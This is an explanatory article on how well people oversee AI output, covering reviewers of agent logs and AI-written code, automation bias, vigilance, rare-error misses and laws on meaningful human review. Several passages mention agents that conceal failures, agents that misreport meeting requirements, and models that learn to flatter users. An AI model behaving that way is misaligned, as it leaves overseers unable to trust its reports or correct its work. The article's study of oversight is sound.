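A user can read the agent's record of its steps before relying on the result, instead of approving each action. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this with Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser and lists its actions alongside screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

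In the first study, people supervised three tasks at once and often missed small errors that changed the result. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common cause, which occurred six times, was that the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer.

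The second study tried three ways of summarising the record. With a flowchart of the agent's steps, people recognised 39% of the wrong answers as wrong. With a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they recognised 65%. Each display was used with different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

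For the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full record. New participants each judged eight finished answers, four with the new display and four with the ordinary one. Half of the eight answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
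| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Average confidence when people missed an error | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The small difference in accuracy amounts to two more correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with each display, and that the two extra correct judgements came from right answers they no longer rejected. People therefore caught no more errors with the new display, and those who missed errors became more confident. One possible reason is that the checklist followed the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the display showed a green tick.

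The study had only 12 participants, so the average differences in accuracy, time and confidence could all be due to chance. It still gives reason not to judge a review tool by how quickly people work with it or how confident they feel.

### Reviewing AI-written code

Software teams usually review code before they merge it into the main program. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but passed the automatic checks. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions and that passing them did not guarantee correct code.

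People fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden defects, or 39%. They readily identified defects when the checks failed and a comment also pointed out the problem. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they left a hidden defect, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners 17%, but people with more experience of AI agents did no better than others. The share fixed ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so the average depends on which defects the researchers chose.

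These participants were checking code they had asked the agent to write, and many treated passing the checks as enough. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, who found agent-written code difficult to review. Some also took test results as a guarantee that the code was correct. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), researchers watched 14 coding sessions, and only two participants caught security problems that nobody had told them to look for. One noticed that the AI's code would let any user change another user's profile, and the other asked the AI whether there was anything else to worry about.

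Developers say they hold AI-written code to a higher standard. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners, of whom 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving AI-written code. If doubts remained, 43.9% said they would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for one written by a person. But in an experiment with 385 participants, labelling a proposed revision as AI-written had no statistically supported effect on their decisions (*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, 2026). Participants accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex.

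The survey answers may describe what developers intend to do more than what they actually do. In another survey, *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), only 25% of 116 respondents said they thoroughly read every line of AI-written code before running it. All but one had accepted code that later turned out to have a subtle bug.

Records of real projects show that many AI-written changes get little human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in popular software projects. About 61% had no recorded review, and only about 16% had a recorded review involving a person. Some maintainers may have read the code without commenting.

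*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed one software company from January 2024 to April 2026, as AI came to write about 90% of its pull requests. The number of pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

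Reviewers at the company seem to have checked AI-written changes at least as carefully as others. Changes labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review than other changes of similar size by the same developers. The fall in human review has more to do with the volume of code than with how reviewers treat AI-written changes.

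The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so quality did not suddenly collapse. But reversals are a crude measure of what reviewers missed, because developers may fix a defect without reversing the change that caused it.

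## Why reviewers miss errors, and what helps them

A bank clerk approves a refund that an AI system has addressed to the wrong customer. She may have trusted the system, lost concentration after two hours at the screen, or seen so few mistakes that she no longer expected one. She may have clicked "approve" so often that she stopped reading. She may not have known what happened earlier in the case, or may have forgotten how to check an account herself. The bank's records look the same whatever the cause, but the remedies differ. For example, a break helps a clerk who is losing concentration but not one who has forgotten how to check an account.

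### Trusting the machine and starting from its answer

A reviewer with automation bias may never look at the evidence that would have shown her the error. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, quotes research by Skitka and colleagues suggesting that automated cues make people less likely to seek other information or to think hard about the information they have. Parasuraman and Riley call such overreliance on automation "misuse".

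Anchoring is the tendency for an answer seen first to pull a person's own estimate towards it. A colleague's number can have this effect too, so anchoring doesn't depend on trusting machines. In the experiment with Greek teachers, much of the grading error remained whether the grade supposedly came from a colleague or an AI, which fits anchoring. The teachers' extra deference to harsh grades labelled as AI-made is closer to automation bias.

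Wrong suggestions can make reviewers much less accurate. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, each shown with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. The radiologists saw each suggestion while rating the mammogram, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from trust and how much from anchoring. The suggestions were also simulated and often wrong, so the results don't predict error rates in a clinic.

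Clinicians also accept wrong answers from real tools. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which they accepted a computer's incorrect diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, the patient received unnecessary drugs.

The evidence is mixed on whether time pressure makes reviewers miss more errors. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not make pathologists switch from right answers to the AI's wrong ones more often. Self-confidence may matter more. The paper cites work by Lee and Moray, who found that people tend to go along with a system when they trust it more than their own ability.

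### Judging before the model's answer appears

The most direct remedy for anchoring is to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the model's. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports on research in which both laypeople and physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation first. Ghanem points out that judging first also makes reviewers a more independent check on the machine.

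A reviewer who judges a case before seeing the model's output can still defer to the model afterwards. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* studied trainee radiologists who rated mammograms, then saw an AI's assessment and could revise their ratings. When they changed a rating, the reasons were split fairly evenly between the AI pointing out something they had overlooked, trusting the AI more than their own judgement, and no clear reason. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI, so they may have become surer without seeing anything new in the image. Judging the case first probably reduces automation bias without removing it. It also leaves a record of the first judgement, so a hospital can check whether the changes were improvements.

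Requiring reviewers to decide before they see the system's proposal takes time. A bank clerk who must decide each refund first is doing the work that the bank bought the system to do. The safety net in German breast screening shows alerts for only some examinations, but the radiologist still has to read all of them.

### Telling the reviewer how far to trust an answer

A confidence signal is quicker, because the reviewer can concentrate on the answers it marks as doubtful. Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, published in June 2026. Seventy-two physicians trained in using AI each diagnosed six fictitious patients. They could consult recommendations that ChatGPT-5.1 had written in advance, and the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six.

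Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw a two-part nudge, meaning a cue that steers people's attention without restricting what they can do. The first part gave ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, to remind them that it makes mistakes. The second was a score and a traffic light for each recommendation. According to the trial's registration, three AI models rated their confidence in the recommendation, and their average set the colour:

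- Red meant that the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy.
- Orange meant that it was above that level but below 100%.
- Green meant that all three models were 100% confident.

Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the same group's earlier trial, with 44 physicians, wrong advice had lowered scores by 14 points. If wrong advice did similar damage in this trial, the nudge recovered about half the loss, but the trials used different models and physicians.

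The 7.6 points are an average over cases with wrong advice and cases with right advice, so they don't measure how often physicians resisted the errors or how much the warnings hurt their performance when the advice was right. If all six cases count equally, physicians could have gained 15.2 points on the cases with wrong advice and stayed the same on the others. They could also have gained 20 points on the cases with wrong advice and lost 4.8 on the others because they doubted good advice. Such a loss is plausible, since a correct recommendation would get an orange light if even one of the three models was 99% confident.

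The trial tested both parts of the nudge together, so it cannot show whether the traffic light would work without the accuracy figure. It may also overstate how well the traffic light works. The raters judged errors that people had inserted, which can be easier to catch than a model's own. One of the three raters was GPT-5.1, which also wrote the advice and might miss its own natural mistakes for the same reasons it made them. In a hospital, far fewer than half of the recommendations would be seriously wrong, so a larger share of the warnings would be false alarms.

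Other cues can lead reviewers to trust wrong answers. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* reports that physicians resisted far fewer wrong answers when a citation seemed to support the answer. The evidence on explanations is mixed. *From model failure to system harm*, a review of AI safety in healthcare, cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Explanations that highlighted parts of the image did not significantly protect against this. But Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) found that written explanations of the reasoning behind a diagnosis helped physicians correct the model's errors. Physicians can check such reasoning against the facts of the case, while highlighting shows them only which parts of the image the model used.

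### Losing attention on a long watch

Vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that seldom happens, can fail even in someone who doesn't trust the machine at all. In the 1940s the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed signals, so the psychologist Norman Mackworth built a test. For two hours, people watched a pointer move round a blank dial in regular steps and responded when it occasionally made a double step. Mackworth reported in *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search* (1948) that they detected about 10% fewer signals after half an hour, and that their performance then declined more slowly.

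In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial plants and aircraft, Bainbridge (1983) concluded from this research that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor it, and someone then has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers often made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Checklists for people reviewing AI can fail in the same way. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people caught no more errors with a checklist of an agent's work, linked to its full record, than with the ordinary display.

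The evidence for breaks is stronger. In Mackworth's experiments, people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest did not show the usual decline in detection. Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks for people who oversee agents. Rest should help with fading attention but not with automation bias, which appears from the first case.

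### Missing errors because they are rare

Rarity also makes people miss things, even when they can look for as long as they like. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts such searches with vigilance experiments, where the signal appears only briefly. A mammogram stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on, but only three or four in every thousand women screened in North America have cancer.

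People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated this with simulated baggage X-rays in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people were about four times as likely to miss a target when 1% of images contained one as when half did. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (2026), Caruso, Fox and colleagues report that rarity alone can raise the share missed from 10% to between 30% and 40%, and that trained radiologists and airport screeners are affected too.

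Caruso and colleagues attribute the tendency to miss rare targets mainly to a change in the threshold c rather than in d′, the ability to tell wrong from right. People who rarely find a target demand more evidence before they report one, and they give up sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of research on baggage screening, reports that people looked at fewer objects and answered "nothing there" faster when threats were rare. The title of a 2026 study gives another explanation: *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. If this is right, rarity causes some of the misses by weakening attention.

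A higher threshold for flagging errors is partly rational, because most cases are fine, but it becomes a problem when a missed error does much more harm than a false alarm, as with a cancer or a deleted database. A better model makes fewer errors, which can raise the threshold further, so its reviewers may catch a smaller share of the errors that remain.

Most laboratory attempts to stop people missing rare targets have failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that helped was giving people short bursts of cases in which targets were common and they learned whether they had been right, but this also increased false alarms. Rewards may also help. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people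 detected rare targets better when rewards were unequal than when they were equal, though rarity still influenced them more than reward did.

### Seeded errors as training

Deliberately seeded errors measure a reviewer's catch rate and may also raise it by making errors seem more common. Airports already have software for this, which tests screeners with fictitious weapons and tells them immediately when they spot one.

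Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the idea on students who searched for a letter T among Ls. One real display in ten contained a T. In one condition, the researchers added 50 displays with a T to the 250 real ones and circled the letter after each response. Students in this condition found more of the real Ts, and false alarms stayed at about 2% or below.

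In a second experiment, however, students searched for both T and O, and when every seeded target was a T, they became no better at finding O. A third experiment, which tracked eye movements, suggests why. Students looked first at letters resembling the target that the researchers had seeded most often, but they didn't look at more letters. A bank that seeds only duplicate payments is therefore unlikely to make its clerks better at noticing refunds to the wrong customer.

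The gain was also modest. In the eye-tracking experiment, students found 75.6% of real targets with seeding and 68.0% without it, so they missed about a quarter fewer with seeding. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases into a breast-screening task did no better than having two people screen.

Bainbridge warned that if an organisation deliberately makes a machine fail more often to keep its operator alert, the operator will stop trusting the machine. Planting errors for reviewers to find is a less crude version of this remedy, and telling them straight away which errors were planted should limit the loss of trust. Feedback on ordinary cases may do harm, however, because a reviewer who is told "correct" after each approval learns that errors are rare. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments on road hazards and blood cells in which people missed more of the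 rare targets only if they learned the result after every case.

### Approving too often

Approval fatigue comes from too many requests. Unlike a person watching a radar screen, who has too little to do, a developer might answer a prompt every minute, and most of her answers make no difference. After enough prompts, she approves them to get on with her work.

There is little evidence that approval fatigue is a separate cause. In Anthropic's experiment, testers who saw the dangerous command late in a session were less likely to stop it. They had answered more prompts, but they had also worked for longer and seen a longer run of harmless commands, so approval fatigue, fading attention or the rarity of dangerous commands could each explain the decline. An experiment could separate these causes by varying the number of prompts while keeping session length and the share of dangerous commands constant.

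Mitchell and colleagues propose asking people less often by setting limits within which the agent can act alone, letting software check whatever needs no judgement, and showing related actions together as one batch. Yan's experiment suggests that fewer requests may not be enough, since people who saw ten requests instead of 18 stopped no more of the overreach. But 18 requests may be too few to tire anyone, so the experiment was a weak test of a remedy for fatigue.

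### Not knowing how things stand

Situation awareness is knowing what is happening in a system and what it means. A reviewer can be alert, sceptical and skilled and still lack it if she joined the work too late. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Operators who have only been supervising an automatic system don't have that time when they suddenly have to take over, so they must act on very little information.

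Automation can also hide a developing fault. Bainbridge described controllers that compensate for a problem until it is too large to correct, so the operator sees normal readings until then. She argued that automatic systems should fail obviously. An agent that works around each failed step without reporting it could hide faults in the same way.

The best-supported remedy is to show reviewers the user's original instruction and a log of the agent's steps, as Hossain and colleagues did. But reviewers then need more time for each action.

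### Losing the skill to check

People gradually get worse at a task when they stop doing it. Bainbridge pointed out that an experienced operator who has spent years watching a machine may in effect be inexperienced when she has to take over. She usually takes over because something has gone wrong, so she needs more skill than usual. The next generation of operators may be worse off, since they will never have run the plant by hand. Bainbridge therefore thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in operator training.

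The best-known evidence on deskilling from AI comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that introduced software to mark possible growths. It compares 795 colonoscopies done without AI before the introduction with 648 done without AI afterwards. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors were experienced, so inexperience does not explain the fall.

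The study was observational, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed between the two periods. The researchers adjusted for some differences and still found a decline. But doctors used to seeing a box around each growth may have searched less actively when it was missing, without having lost the ability to recognise a growth. A few days without the software might cure that habit, whereas lost skill would need retraining. Either way, a doctor who finds fewer growths unaided is less able to notice those the software misses.

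Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. A simulator cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so she wanted it to teach general strategies. Some operators seem to have practised on their own initiative. She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators switching it to manual.

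### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues combine many of these causes into one argument, which they summarise as "oversight degrades the overseer". It has four steps:

1. Reliable oversight requires attention, independent judgement, situation awareness and skill in the underlying task.
2. Long use of automated systems weakens these abilities.
3. The person who hands work to an agent is usually also the one who oversees it, so she loses the abilities as she comes to depend on them.
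4. Companies may train later systems on users' approvals. Tired users approve plans that are fluent, confident and easy to skim, so training produces more of them, and users then check even less.

The first two steps rest on decades of research on automation and newer studies of AI, though some of that evidence is weak. For example, the paper cites early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, a task very different from approving software changes. Evidence about people overseeing agents comes largely from interviews with developers and personal accounts, including a blog post and an anonymous Reddit post.

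The third and fourth steps are mostly inference. This is a position paper with no new data, and the evidence it describes doesn't come from tracking the same overseers for months to see whether they catch fewer errors. Mitchell and colleagues call the feedback loop "potential". The loop is plausible, because other research shows that models can learn to flatter users and that agents sometimes conceal failures, but nobody has shown that approvals by tired overseers have made a deployed agent harder to oversee.

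People who make this argument also tend to treat using AI and overseeing it as the same activity. Most of the evidence for skill loss concerns people who let a machine do their work. A radiologist who reads every image before seeing the software's answer oversees the software and still practises her skill. At the software company that He and colleagues followed, reviewers wrote slightly more comments on changes labelled as AI-written than on comparable ones, which a simple decline in scrutiny would not explain.

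Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as they happen. This explains why agents are harder to oversee, but not why people couldn't learn to oversee them. A better test of whether people can learn would follow two groups of reviewers for a year, one of which regularly works without AI, and measure both with the same kinds of seeded error.

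### What the remedies cost

Most of these remedies appear to lack a test in ordinary work with AI.

| Remedy | Best test so far | Evidence from ordinary work | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging first | Experiments with clinicians | Standard in some breast screening, but without a comparison of the order | As long as doing the task unaided |
| Confidence signals | 72 physicians with fictitious patients | None found | Little |
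| Seeded errors | Students searching for letters | Airports use them, but mainly for training and monitoring | One extra case for every three to five real ones in the experiments |
| Checklists | Twelve people judging an agent's answers | None found | Little |
| Breaks and rotation | Mackworth's laboratory watch | None found for AI reviewers | Extra staff, unless people do other work in between |
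| Unaided practice | None found | None found | The difference between unaided and assisted work |

Having reviewers form their own view before they see the AI's decision can change whether review is worthwhile. The bank's clerk reviews 1,000 refunds at a cost of £1 per review. Of these, 100 are wrong, and the bank loses £60 on each wrong refund it pays. If forming her own view first doubles the time she needs, review costs another £1,000, and she must catch 17 more errors to cover it, raising her catch rate from 50% to 67%. If the system improves until only ten refunds are wrong, catching them all would save £600, less than the £1,000 that ordinary review costs.

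Seeding errors has a similar drawback, because it is hardest to justify when real errors are rare, which is also when reviewers are most likely to miss them. Suppose the bank adds one seeded error for every three real cases, and the clerk then misses about a quarter fewer errors, as the students did in the eye-tracking experiment. The extra cases cost about £330. She catches about 12 more errors if there are 100 real ones, worth roughly £700, but only about one more if there are ten, worth roughly £70. Seeding could still be justified when errors are rare if each one is very expensive.

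Unaided practice can also harm patients. If the software helps as much as it did in the first colonoscopy trial that Sánchez describes, a hospital that switched it off for 100 patients to keep its doctors in practice would miss adenomas in about 14 of them. The hospital could avoid this by having the doctor search unaided first and then turning the software on for a second look, though the procedure would take longer.

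## Real and nominal human review in law and public decisions

An organisation that finds these remedies too expensive may still have to keep a person in the process. Many laws regulate decisions made by a machine alone more strictly than those a person makes with a machine's help, so courts and regulators have to work out when a person's approval is enough for a decision to count as human.

### A clerk, an official and an expert

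A reasonable starting point is that a decision is human if someone considered the case herself and could have changed the outcome.

Suppose a bank clerk receives a credit score with each loan application and refuses everyone whose score is low. Her record doesn't show whether she reads each file and agrees with the score or simply copies it. The bank could find out by giving her an application whose file contradicts its low score, perhaps because the score counts a stranger's debt against the applicant. If she refuses that application too, she is probably deciding by the score alone. This test uses a seeded error, one of the indicators of real review described earlier.

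A welfare official who has ten seconds for a file that takes four minutes to read cannot consider most of the evidence, even if she has all the training and authority she needs. Her review has some value because she might still stop a payment of £1 million to a pensioner, but the system decides every case in which the mistake isn't obvious at a glance.

A doctor who may reject an AI system's recommendation, but must justify each rejection in writing, still makes the decision. However, the requirement can bias her toward agreeing if she can do so without giving a reason. If each justification takes 15 minutes, disagreeing four times takes her an hour.

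Requiring approval to override a recommendation doesn't always stop people from disagreeing with it. Staff at a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, see a risk score when they decide whether to investigate a call, and they need a supervisor's approval to override some recommendations. For a time, a technical fault produced wrong scores for some families. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed approval to override it. The staff could also look up the family's records and compare them with the score.

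### The EU's rule on solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One example in the GDPR is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Organisations may make such decisions only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Organisations that rely on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

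Because of the word "solely", the rule seems easy to avoid by having a person approve the result. The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) limited this loophole in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay loans. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data behind it. The company told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the weight of each factor secret and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

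The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA, the agency that calculated the score, would have no duty to explain it, and the bank generally couldn't explain it because it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated it.

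Under the ruling, if a clerk follows the score every time, the decision may already have been made before she opens the file, and her approval cannot make it a human decision. But the judges did not say in what percentage of cases a lender must follow a score for it to play a "determining role", and they relied on the German court's findings without examining how bank staff worked. A lender whose staff checked every low score and found nearly all of them justified would also refuse almost everyone with a low score, so it would presumably need other evidence that its staff were deciding.

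The ruling did not make credit scoring illegal. It left the German court to determine whether German law provides a valid exception.

Regulators have begun to impose large fines under Article 22. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over driver accounts that Uber had deactivated between 2018 and 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. Part of the fine was for failing to inform drivers properly. The authority's deputy chair said a human should have reviewed these decisions first, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Uber has appealed. Its spokesperson told Reuters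 that its policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*).

Article 22 may change. The European Commission proposed weakening it as part of a wider revision of EU digital law. *The Digital Omnibus*, by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reports that a draft compromise between member states left the proposal out.

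### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU and then replaced it. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision depends on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour.

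The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that they replace a general ban with a more permissive system based on safeguards. An organisation can now automate most significant decisions if it informs people and lets them respond, contest the result and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

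The Act does not define "meaningful", but Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), proposed criteria in draft guidance. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a reviewer should have the training to understand the system and its limits, consider the data behind the decision, and have the authority to change it. The review must take place for every person, before the decision applies to them. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions are still solely automated. Designing the system or entering the data does not count as involvement either.

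The ICO therefore counts a decision as human only if a person reviews it before it takes effect. Its *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes this "human involvement" from "human intervention", which people can request after an automated decision.

The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* applies the test to recruitment. Most of the employers the ICO spoke to believed their software only supported decisions, since a manager chose which candidates went through. In one case study, the software rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager's training tells her to review every score, but she chooses to concentrate on the green candidates. Like the official with ten seconds per case, she only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated. A single recruitment round can therefore include human decisions about the strongest candidates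 and automated ones about the weakest.

Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes earlier ICO advice that reviewers must feel confident they won't be penalised for overriding a system. The ICO also warned that a decision may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output, though routine agreement alone would not be enough.

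Other parts of the 2025 Act set a lower standard. For the intelligence services, a decision is entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. The official with ten seconds per case has that opportunity, so her decisions would not count as entirely automated. Police forces can withhold the usual safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but they must reconsider the decision after the commit point, as soon as reasonably practicable and with meaningful human involvement.

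### What the EU AI Act asks for

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education and border control. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely.

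Providers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, but awareness may not be enough to overcome it. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had been trained to evaluate AI output, yet wrong advice still lowered their scores. Article 14 sets no minimum review time or minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so a provider could supply a warning and an override button without showing that they help anyone catch more errors.

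A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a database. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. It is essential that they do this separately. If each reviewer wrongly confirms 30% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 9%. If the second reviewer copies the first, or the same resemblance misleads both, the figure could be as high as 30%.

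EU or national lawmakers can waive the requirement for two reviewers in policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. A false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the waiver could remove the second reviewer where people most need one.

These duties do not apply yet. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports a May 2026 agreement on an amendment, including a new timetable. The amendment came into force in July and postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as employment and migration, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

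### Insurance denials approved in bulk

American health insurers often have a doctor approve a refusal to pay for treatment. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), an investigation by the news organisations The Capitol Forum and ProPublica, described how this worked at Cigna, a large insurer. Software compared each treatment with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. It sent the mismatches to the company's doctors, who could reject them in batches without opening the patients' files.

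Over two months in 2022, the doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes per claim, they would have needed 25,000 hours.

Cigna disputed the report, saying that the software was a simple sorting tool, not AI, and that nobody was denied care because it reviewed these claims after treatment. But the patient could still receive a bill, and the decision took effect when Cigna refused to pay. The doctors had the authority to approve a claim but lacked the time and the medical facts to judge whether they should.

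Reviewers at another company reportedly had more information but less freedom. Ross and Herman of the health news site STAT reported in 2023 that a UnitedHealth subsidiary used an algorithm to predict how long older patients would need rehabilitation. Managers told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length, and those who missed the target risked discipline. UnitedHealth said the tool was a guide and did not make coverage decisions. If STAT's account is right, these employees were worse off than the expert who must justify her disagreement, because even a good justification might not have protected them from discipline.

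Several states now require a clinician to make the decision:

- California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or other qualified health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. She must consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's medical history and the patient's individual circumstances.
- Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each such denial individually. She must use independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.
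- Texas's SB 815, in force since September 2025, bars companies that review treatment for insurers from using an automated system to make a denial, even in part.

A law that required only a doctor's signature would have allowed Cigna's process. The California and Arizona laws are better because they specify what the doctor must consider or do. Neither sets a minimum review time, so regulators would need records of how long reviewers spend and which files they open. State insurance laws also generally do not apply to employers who pay for their workers' treatment themselves, and these employers cover a large share of American workers. Utah has moved in the opposite direction for some prescription renewals through a regulatory agreement, described in the next section.

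### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud or serious errors in their childcare benefit claims. Many had to repay tens of thousands of euros, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

From 2013 the authority used a model that gave applications a risk score, and officials checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. One of the model's risk factors was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. In *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International found that the officials received no information about why an application had a high score. They could look for problems in the file, but they could not tell whether the score came from a suspicious document or from the parent's nationality.

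Officials also had little power to make the outcome fair. The authority applied the law as all or nothing, an interpretation the country's highest administrative court accepted until 2019. A parent who could not prove that she had paid a small part of the childcare costs might have to repay the whole year's benefit, so an official who found a real but minor mistake was expected to impose a ruinous penalty.

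In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser inside the authority, wrote that it had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice, and she did not have the power to correct the error herself.

The model was only one cause of the affair. Fraud investigators also targeted all the parents who used certain childcare agencies, without needing a risk score. A better explanation of each score would have helped officials notice discrimination, but it would not have changed the all-or-nothing rule.

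### Targets in war

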